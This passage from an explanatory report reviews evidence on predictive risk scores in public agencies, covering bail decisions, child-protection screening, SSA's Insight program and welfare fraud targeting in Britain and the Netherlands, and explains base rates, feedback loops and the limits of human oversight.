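| People | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged wrongly | 20 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

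Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't equalise all of these measures, so someone has to decide which matters most. The measures are also hard to check. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) explains that the same problem of missing outcomes makes algorithmic discrimination difficult to measure.

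### What does deep learning add?

Most risk tools in criminal justice use simple statistics, though more flexible models do somewhat better in some studies. In New York, boosted trees, a flexible method that is not deep learning, produced gains about 25% larger than logistic regression did.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that the trees and the regression differed most on the riskiest defendants. The two methods agreed on 73% of the defendants they placed in the riskiest quarter, but on only 31% of those they placed in the riskiest 1%. Among the released defendants whom only the trees placed in that 1%, 54% missed court, compared with 40% of those whom only the regression placed there. A flexible model like the trees is therefore most useful to an agency that can act on only a few cases.

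Angelova and colleagues also tried boosted trees, which reduced misconduct by 0.4 percentage points compared with the city's points system. The points system had already improved on the judges' decisions by 2.4 percentage points, so most of the potential gain came from applying a simple formula consistently.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest this is because flexible methods need data with complicated patterns, and a short table of ages, charges and convictions may contain few. They expect larger gains from text, audio and video. An agency with a short table should therefore try a regression first, and accept a model that is harder to inspect only if it performs clearly better on new cases.

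The Insight program at SSA, the agency that pays American disability benefits, reads disability hearing decisions and flags possible contradictions and departures from policy. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) say in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* that it checks for about 30 kinds of problem. It does not predict whether a claimant is disabled.

SSA had spent years defining those problems. Staff at its appeals office had mapped about 2,000 possible types of decision, adopted a narrower definition of a good decision and recorded why cases went back to judges. This gave Insight a much clearer target than "a correct decision".

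The office studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts could use the program. The results appear in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019):

| | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases returned to the analyst for more work | 12.6% | 21.5% |

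Analysts who used Insight also took 4.7 fewer days per case. A second study checked two of the program's flags and found that they were correct more than 86% of the time. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many errors the program missed.

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of Insight because analysts chose whether to use it, and more careful analysts may have done so more often. It also provides little evidence about deep learning. The Social Security Administration's *INSIGHT*, an entry in the federal data catalogue, mentions language processing and machine learning, while Glaze and colleagues also refer to rule-based AI at the agency.

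SSA later gave Insight to the hearing offices, hoping judges would correct errors before issuing decisions. The SSA Office of the Inspector General could not tell whether this improved draft decisions or reduced the number of decisions the appeals office sent back, because SSA had not collected enough information. SSA also had not asked its policy office whether Insight's flags correctly identified breaches of policy.

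## Do officials decide better with a tool's advice?

A model that predicts better than officials may not improve their decisions, because they may ignore its advice or follow it mainly when it is wrong. To measure the effect of advice, researchers compare decisions made with it to decisions on similar cases made without it. This comparison can mislead if officials choose when to use the tool, which was the weakness of the figures on SSA's Insight program. The most convincing studies therefore randomize when the tool is used.

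Much of this research comes from American child protection. When someone reports that a child may be abused or neglected, staff have a few minutes to *screen* the report, which means deciding whether to send an investigator to the family's home. Agencies can't visit every family, and a needless visit is intrusive, but a child whom staff overlook may be badly hurt.

### Fewer injuries in a Colorado county

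Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, describe a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to screen new reports. A tool estimated how likely the agency was to remove each child from home within two years, and turned the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Software randomly assigned each household to a group whose scores the team could see or a control group whose scores stayed hidden. A household stayed in the same group if it was reported again. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where they could see it.

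Grimon and Mills used hospital records to judge the decisions. Removals and repeat reports depend partly on the habits of caseworkers and neighbours, so hospital visits are a more independent sign of harm. Their index of harm combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergencies and exposure to drugs.

Children in the group with visible scores had 21% fewer injury admissions, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17 in the control group. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the injury result does not meet the usual 5% standard. The index as a whole fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just meets that standard (p = 0.046).

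The researchers registered the six measures before the trial, but not a way of combining them. Other ways of combining them gave similar estimates, the weakest with p = 0.10. The researchers also found 60% fewer children with extreme levels of harm, though they had not planned that test. They detected no effect on repeat reports or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals. These results are fairly good evidence that the tool helped, but weak evidence about how much it helped.

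### How did the score help if teams did not follow it?

Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score. Seeing the scores did not make them investigate more of the high-scoring children. They seem instead to have chosen better among children with similar scores.

Children whom the teams decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards if the team had seen their scores, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. The agency investigated neither group, so the difference suggests that teams with scores were better at recognising which children were safe. Investigators, who did not see the scores, also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had used the tool, compared with 6% in the control group.

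The tool used data on the family's past contact with the agency but not the new allegation. Workers had just heard the allegation and could look up the family's history, but that history was scattered through the records. When they could see a score, their notes more often mentioned siblings or custody, and more often used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

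Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The evidence fits this explanation, but it doesn't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider that history.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. A real test was impossible because state law requires an investigation of some allegations and forbids it for others, whatever the score. They took the control group and simulated investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores:

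- Where the workers' real decision agreed with the tool, the outcome was known.
- Where workers had investigated a child whom the tool would have passed over, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit.
- Where the tool would have investigated a child whom workers had passed over, they tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit helps.

The second assumption favours the tool. Even so, under realistic assumptions about the benefit of a visit, the tool alone did no better than workers who had its advice. It would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than workers did on their own.

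A milder alternative is to require an investigation whenever the score is very high. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom workers did not investigate went on to suffer far more harm than average. When workers could see the score, the children with a score of 20 whom they did not investigate suffered only slightly more harm than average. Requiring an investigation would therefore have added little once workers had the tool.

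### Smaller effects in other counties

Douglas County, also in Colorado, introduced a similar tool, but it rarely changed caseworkers' decisions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see scores. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team was about to drop a report of physical abuse with unexplained cuts but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to alert colleagues who were already dealing with the child.

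Caseworkers found scores in the middle of the range useless, since they had to make a yes-or-no decision. They accepted without comment the scores that matched their own judgement. When a score did not match, they usually explained it away, often by saying that the tool gave too much weight to old events or had no information about the present. That criticism was fair, because the tool did not use the new report. But they also wrongly assumed that it counted parents' criminal records.

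The transcripts come from a larger trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman. Teams with scores investigated slightly more high-risk cases, with no matching change for low-risk ones, and spent a little less time discussing cases. The trial can't show whether children were safer, because the pandemic disrupted it and the county randomised teams and days instead of households, so a family could be in the control group one month and the treatment group the next.

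In another western county, a technical fault created a natural experiment. After the agency launched its tool in December 2021, the score appeared in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan studied the county's records for 2020 to 2023. The records contain about 130,000 observations, one for each child on each report, but the main analyses use between 6,845 and about 22,800. They report that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk children and moved some families to a less formal kind of inquiry. The effects faded even as teams used the tool more often. Staff may have learned from the tool or stopped paying attention to it.

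This evidence is much weaker than a trial. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, but the researchers couldn't check whether that gap existed before the launch because the timestamps were unreliable. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over time, but according to the limitations section, the missing times made such a comparison impossible. The results also vary with the method. Vaithianathan helped develop tools of this kind, including the one in Grimon and Mills' trial, so she deserves credit for reporting such modest effects.

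A newer trial, reported in Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026), found larger changes. It randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors used a risk score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. When they had the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and fewer children were reported again. The trial found no sign of wider racial disparities. Fewer later reports may mean that children were safer, but children in foster care also live among different adults, who may be more or less likely to report a problem. Hospital records would help to distinguish between these explanations.

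### A bail recommendation that left the error rate unchanged

A judge at a bail hearing usually has less to go on than a child-protection team, whose members have a family's history and a fresh allegation and can consult each other. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial with a single judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scored defendants on age and nine facts about their criminal history, then recommended either cash bail or a *signature bond*, which lets a defendant go without paying a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of the 1,891 hearings, chosen at random.

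The researchers could not observe how people with cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, which is the selective labels problem again. But randomisation lets them compare error rates anyway. Call a decision wrong if someone on a signature bond misses court, or if the judge demands cash from someone who would have come without it. Among all defendants, let

- m be the share who receive a signature bond and miss court,
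- b be the share from whom the judge demands cash, and
- q be the share who would miss court if everyone had a signature bond.

Records show m and b but not q. Of the people in q, the judge demanded cash from q − m, so the share who faced a needless demand is b − (q − m). Adding the missed cases gives

share of wrong decisions = m + b − (q − m) = 2m + b − q

The hearings were randomly assigned to include the recommendation or not, so q is about the same in both groups and cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's.

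The difference was close to zero, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge agreed with the tool in 76% of hearings after seeing its recommendation and would have agreed in about 70% without it. Either way, the judge demanded cash in roughly 25% of hearings, while the tool recommended it in about 36%. The tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime, mostly by demanding cash needlessly. An LLM deciding alone also did worse than the judge, though the paper dates from October 2024 and today's models are much more capable.

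In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the introduction of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason was that judges continued to be lenient with young defendants, who tend to reoffend but whom courts have long treated as less to blame. Judges who depart from a score for that reason are pursuing an aim that the score leaves out, and may still have judged the risk correctly. A study that counts only reoffending will therefore make their decisions look worse than they are.

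### Why do the results differ?

Advice is most likely to help when officials have useful information that the model lacks. Colorado's workers had the allegation, while the tool had a summary of the past. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a review of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI. However, the Wisconsin judge outperformed the tool and still gained nothing from it, so having better information isn't enough unless the tool also adds something.

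The order of the meeting might explain the difference between Douglas County and Grimon and Mills' trial. Extra information can't explain it, because caseworkers in both had the same kind. In Grimon and Mills' county, someone read out the score after the allegation and before the team deliberated. Douglas County told its teams to reach an initial view before looking at the score, so by then they had a position to defend. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but an agency could do so cheaply by randomising when teams see the score. Looking later does have the advantage of protecting the team's own judgement from the tool's influence.

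Working in a team may also help, because a colleague can object if someone misreads a score. In Grimon and Mills' trial, larger teams reduced some disparities between groups of children more than smaller teams did, but the agency did not assign team sizes at random. Staff in Douglas County also worked in teams, so group discussion evidently doesn't guarantee that a score will have much effect.

A tool's effect also depends on whether it gives a score or recommends an action. Albright (2023) used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. If judges would otherwise have been lenient to 50 of 100 borderline defendants, they would be lenient to 65 to 70 with the recommendation.

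Albright's explanation is that a judge who is blamed for releasing someone can point to the tool's recommendation to release. Judges may face public anger when someone they release commits a violent crime, while a needless detention seldom makes the news. A recommendation can therefore change a decision without giving the judge new information about the defendant.

In child protection the same pressure pushes towards intervention, because the mistake everyone hears about is failing to protect a child. One Douglas County team worried that the score would lead a supervisor to overturn its decision not to investigate. A tool's colour coding can also act as a recommendation. Haim and Vaithianathan compared children with nearly identical risks on either side of the points where the display changed colour. They found that the step from orange to red raised the rate of investigation, but found little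 effect at most of the other steps.

Since 2016, screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a score for reports of possible neglect (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The county may still dismiss those reports. But if the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, the screen shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the number. The county then investigates by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to.

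*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 such reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than about white children. That gap narrowed by 3.3 points, mostly among the high-risk cases to which the default usually applies. The racial gap in removals within three months narrowed by about half.

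Other changes in the county could explain part of a before-and-after difference. For removals, the researchers also used a comparison group of abuse reports, which the county must always investigate by law, and got similar results, which strengthens the case that the tool was responsible.

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that other agencies consider a similar default, with written reasons for any override, because a score that staff may ignore can soon lose its effect. But in Grimon and Mills' study, teams used an optional score well, and a compulsory visit would have added little. An agency could start with an optional score and add a default only if staff are overlooking high-risk children whom a visit would probably have helped.

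### Did officials become more consistent?

Most of these studies don't test whether a tool makes officials' decisions more consistent, although consistency is one of the main reasons agencies give for buying such tools. Outcomes can improve while decisions become less consistent. Suppose two supervisors each investigate 40% of similar low-risk reports. One trusts the new tool and starts investigating only 25%, while the other ignores it. Fewer families now face a needless visit, but a family's chance of one now depends on which supervisor handles the report.

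| Study | What the researchers measured | Did they test for consistency between officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Investigations, discussions and hospital visits | No |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Investigations, repeat reports and removals | No, though they show that supervisors differ |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Discussions and changes of mind | No |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Errors in bail decisions | No, as there was only one judge |
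| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Racial gaps in investigations and removals | Yes, but only in the size of those gaps |

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that screeners treated Black and white families more similarly after the tool was introduced. That is encouraging, but two screeners can have the same racial gap and still disagree about many individual families. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's earlier evaluation for Allegheny County, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), covered consistency, accuracy, workload and disparities. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both measures depend partly on what other people did after the screening decision.

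Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that such tools can reduce inconsistent screening, but they did not test whether the tool narrowed differences between supervisors. They show at most that decisions moved slightly closer to the tool's score.

### Too much trust, or trust only when it suits

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. This would spread the tool's mistakes to every office that uses it. *Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow advice only when it matches one's existing beliefs, such as a stereotype about a group. This would let officials keep their prejudices and cite the computer in support.

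*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people are more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. Participants read about an imaginary personnel decision at a school and received a prediction about the teachers, along with other information that cast doubt on it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The other two experiments confirmed this.

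The second experiment, with 904 people, did find selective adherence. Participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about a teacher's ethnic background, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to the danger. If they are right, officials may become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

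These experiments show that people don't trust an algorithm more than an expert, but they may still follow both too readily. A technical fault in Allegheny County, which for a time caused the tool to show some wrong scores, allowed a more direct test of whether people follow a tool too readily. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied decisions from that period and, as Rittenhouse and colleagues report, found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. The screeners could read the family's records and hear the allegation, which gave them a way to notice that a score made no sense.

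Douglas County's caseworkers showed little automation bias, but they did something similar to selective adherence by questioning only the scores that differed from their own judgment. The transcripts show no sign that this had to do with race or other stereotypes. It does mean that a team will accept a wrong score without discussion when it matches their mistaken first impression, and will become more confident as a result.

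### Can officials be relied on to catch a tool's mistakes?

Many governments respond to worries about automation by requiring a person to oversee the tool. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they override good advice and accept bad advice. Requiring oversight anyway makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools, and shifts the blame for failures from those who chose the tool to the official who used it. Green wants agencies to provide evidence in advance that both the tool and the proposed oversight work.

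Some of the field evidence supports him. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study got worse results by overriding the algorithm than they would have by following it. Douglas County's caseworkers sometimes rejected scores because they were wrong about what the tool counted. If officials don't know what goes into a score, they can't work out what it leaves out.

Other results suggest that Green's claim is too general. Allegheny's screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores. Colorado's teams constantly departed from the scores, and children probably benefited. The judge in Wisconsin rejected a lot of needlessly harsh advice and made no more errors with the tool than without it. This oversight succeeded, but not buying the tool would have been a simpler way to avoid the bad advice.

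Green's pessimism rests partly on online experiments, including his own with Yiling Chen, in which members of the public predicted defendants' behaviour from short descriptions. These participants had almost no information that the algorithm lacked. Grimon and Mills point out that such results may not carry over to professionals in complex services. Green's argument is much stronger when officials have only the information the model uses, as with many benefit claims.

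The trials don't show that the policies he criticises work, however. A rule that a person must look at every result doesn't ensure that the person has separate information, has time to use it or is willing to take the blame for disagreeing. Colorado's workers were trained with examples of misleading scores and could spend 15 minutes or more on a hard case, and their managers told them that the tool was not meant to replace them. Another agency can't assume that it will get the same results just by requiring a person to approve the tool's output.

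### Do officials lose skill?

An official who always sees a score may become worse at deciding without one. Officials need that skill when the tool breaks down, and also to oversee the tool when it is working. There is little direct evidence on this from public agencies.

Grimon and Mills' trial offers slight evidence that workers did not lose skill by using the tool. If they had, their decisions about families with hidden scores should have got worse, and the tool's apparent benefit should have grown. That benefit stayed about the same through the first three-quarters of the trial. But the estimates for each period are imprecise, and 17 months is short compared with a career. At the end, supervisors also still remembered that the score only summarised a family's history.

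New staff may be more at risk of relying too much on a tool than experienced staff. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of screeners at a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the tool's scores more closely than those of colleagues who had done the job before it arrived. Relying on the scores may be sensible for beginners, but child-protection agencies lose staff quickly, and within a few years an office may have nobody who learned to screen reports without them.

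The clearest measurement of skill loss after using such tools comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not randomise patients, so differences between those examined before and after may explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from judging a family's situation, and may fade faster.

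Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) described a similar case in office work, in which a company stopped using its accounting software and found that employees had forgotten how to do the work themselves. That was a single firm, and routine accounting is more like calculating a benefit than screening a report of neglect.

An agency could check whether screeners' unaided judgment changes after it introduces a tool, while still using the tool on real families' cases. Once a year, it could test screeners on old reports whose outcomes are known, without showing them the tool's scores. It would need to run the first test before introducing the tool, to have a baseline for comparison.

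## What happens when a model chooses whom to investigate?

Benefits agencies, much like child-protection teams, use risk scores to choose which cases to check. An official usually decides what happens to the benefit claim afterwards, and agencies often cite this as the main safeguard. But a review can do harm even if the official confirms that every payment was right.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) carries out *Targeted Case Reviews* of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. A review can find that someone has been paid too little as well as too much, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. Claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, which may include documents from years ago, and risk losing their benefit if they fail. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*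 takes these details from research by the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, which puts the number of reviews at over a million a year.

Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old in Bristol whose first review lasted 11 months and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. Her doctor told DWP that she was a suicide risk. DWP is supposed to wait at least six months between reviews, but it began another less than three months later, and one more in November 2026, again slightly too early. It has apologised and told her there will be no more reviews. There is no evidence that a model selected her. However, unless the agency programs it to leave a gap between reviews, a model that ranks claims by risk will tend to pick the same people repeatedly, because their circumstances stay much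 the same.

### A good model whose flags are mostly wrong

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2% (the *base rate*) are wrong. Its model flags 70% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| **Total** | **11,200** | **88,800** | **100,000** |

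Only 1,400 of the 11,200 flags, or 12.5%, are right. This is much better than chance, since 11,200 reviews chosen at random would find about 224 wrong claims. Yet seven out of eight people the model flags have claimed correctly, because there are many more correct claims it can flag by mistake than wrong claims it can find.

In general, if b is the base rate, s is the share of wrong claims that the model catches and f is the share of correct claims that it flags, then

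share of flags that are right = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

In this example, f would have to fall from 10% to about 1.4% for half the flags to be right. If 20% of claims were wrong instead of 2%, the original model's flags would be right 64% of the time.

Whether 9,800 false flags are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that the decisive difference between systems is who bears the consequences of such errors. Los Angeles County uses a model to prevent homelessness, and a false flag there mainly means that the county spends money on someone who would have managed anyway. Michigan's MiDAS system falsely accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and it took nine years and a $20 million settlement to undo the policy.

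### How past investigations shape new ones

Agencies train these models on records of past investigations, which reflect where officials chose to look. Suppose a city has two districts with 10,000 claims each, and 5% of the claims in each are wrong. Each year the agency checks 2,000 claims in the north and 500 in the south, and finds 100 errors in the north and 25 in the south. If the agency treats every unchecked claim as correct, the north appears to have four times as many errors.

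A model trained on these records will give northern claims higher scores. If the agency then divides its 2,500 checks in proportion to the recorded errors, it will again make 2,000 checks in the north and find another 100 errors there. This is a *feedback loop*, in which the model's choices produce the data that seem to confirm them. The agency may do even worse if it checks the highest-scoring claims first, because it could make all 2,500 checks in the north and find no errors in the south.

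Training only on the checked claims would solve the problem in this example, since 5% of them were wrong in each district. But this works only if officials chose claims in the same way in both districts and checked them equally thoroughly. If they checked southern claims at random and northern ones only after a tip-off, the north's checked claims would contain a higher share of errors even if its claims as a whole did not.

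A model that has learned an office's habits applies them to every claimant, as a coded rule would. To break the feedback loop, the agency could check 400 randomly chosen claims in each district every year. It would find about 20 errors in each, showing that the districts had similar error rates.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Much of the harm had causes other than the algorithm, although people often call the affair an algorithm scandal.

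The huge debts came from a rule about the share of childcare costs that parents had to pay themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid all of it, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose a mother received €10,000 towards a bill of €12,000 but could prove payments of only €11,800. She would have to repay the full €10,000 because she could not account for €200. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

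The risk model influenced which parents had to produce such proof. It scored applications, and officials examined the riskiest by hand. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials received no explanation for high scores.

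Officials also did serious harm without using the model. In 2014, they suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of more than 200 parents who used it, without first examining each family's case. They withheld documents that parents needed for their appeals. They labelled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders on little evidence, and this label prevented those parents from repaying in affordable instalments.

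Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but a parent with €200 missing would still have owed €10,000. A proportionate rule would have prevented that debt whether a model, an official or a lottery had selected her.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to reinvestigate. The model consisted of boosted decision trees, like the one in the New York bail study, and had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' personal impressions of people. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained the model and its training data, and reported in 2023 that being young, female, a parent or weak in Dutch tended to raise a person's score. The model was trained on about 12,700 earlier investigations, so it could easily have reproduced the habits of the officials who carried them out.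 Rotterdam stopped using the model after the city's audit office warned about biased results.

Amsterdam set out to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to score new welfare applications. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described the project in 2025. The city chose a type of model that people could inspect, gave it only 15 inputs, and left out nationality, gender and age. In tests, an early version still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. This can happen because other facts, such as how often someone has moved, may be related to background. The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training, which nearly removed the gap.

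In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than before, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned Smart Check that November.

The pilot was small, so the change in who was wrongly flagged may partly be chance. The comparison with caseworkers was a stronger reason to stop, because with Smart Check the city would have investigated more people for no clear benefit. But returning to caseworkers does not guarantee fair selection. Amsterdam found Smart Check's biases by measuring them, and it would have to study its caseworkers' choices just as carefully to know whether they were fairer.

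### Britain's Universal Credit models

DWP is testing a machine-learning model that selects claims for Targeted Case Reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Sarah Healey, the department's top civil servant, says the model only helps to prioritise cases, and that DWP will consider alternatives if the model performs badly.

In October 2026, a few weeks before reports of the test, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said that DWP does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That statement is compatible with the test because DWP presents a case review as a check on accuracy, not a fraud investigation, although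 the two may seem the same to a claimant who has 14 days to find old bank statements.

DWP's published fairness findings concern an older model, which scores requests for *advances*, the repayable loans that people can get while waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. Staff review the requests that the model considers high-risk. Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups over the year to March 2025, counting a flag as correct if an official then refused the advance:

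| Group | Compared with | How often the model flagged them | How often those flags were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

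The model's clearest fault was in how it flagged people aged 55 to 65. It flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but those flags were correct little more than half as often. It must therefore have produced at least 2.8 times as many false flags per request in the older group.

The figures for non-UK nationals are harder to interpret. The model flagged their requests 2.27 times as often as UK nationals' requests, and the flags were correct about as often (a ratio of 0.97), so it found about 2.2 times as much apparent fraud per request. But it produced more than twice as many false flags per request. Whether this is fair depends on which measure matters most, as with any imperfect score applied to groups with different rates.

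The model does not seem to use nationality directly. The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, saw classified DWP material and reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was satisfied nationality was not a risk factor in the model. That doesn't explain the gap away, since Amsterdam also left nationality out and still found a gap.

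The Administrative Fairness Lab has said that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged disabled people. In 2024–25, the advances model flagged people who reported an illness much less often than other people. However, not every illness is legally a disability, and the model may have behaved differently in other years.

DWP had minimal concern about discrimination overall but promised to retrain the model. It could test only age, one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Amnesty International told MPs DWP may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

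### Would random selection do as well?

According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, only 21% of Targeted Case Reviews find a payment error. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives a similar figure of 20% for 2024–25, when DWP had not yet deployed a model for these reviews. The percentage is therefore a baseline for judging the new model, not a measure of how well it works.

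A low base rate cannot explain the figure either. DWP also checks a random sample of claims to estimate fraud and error, and in the same year 24% of that sample was wrong. At that base rate, a model as good as the one in the invented example would be right about 69% of the time.

The two error rates can't settle whether DWP's targeting works better than random selection. The rate was higher in the random sample, but DWP fairly objects that this sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. If 10 of the 24 errors in every 100 random claims were trivial, reviewers looking for larger errors would find 14, and a rate of 20% would be an improvement. An MP raised the same problem in 2023, when both methods were finding errors in about 30% of claims, and an official replied that AI could achieve a higher rate (Tech Monitor's *DWP's fraud and error checking AI still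 displaying signs of bias*).

DWP says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion. This figure covers the whole programme, so it is weak evidence about the new model. By March 2025, 1.15 million reviews had saved an estimated £581 million, or about £500 each, including future overpayments that DWP believes it prevented. Peter Schofield, Healey's predecessor, said in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025) that DWP expected to spend £300 million to £400 million a year on reviews and save £3 billion to £4 billion. If these estimates are right, reviewing claims pays for itself, but random reviews might save as much, so the estimates don't show that targeting works. They also leave out the time and worry of the roughly four in five claimants whose payments were correct.

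Overpayments fell from 9.7% to 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Most of the fall came from less earnings fraud, such as undeclared self-employment income. The reviews may have contributed, but DWP was also tightening other controls.

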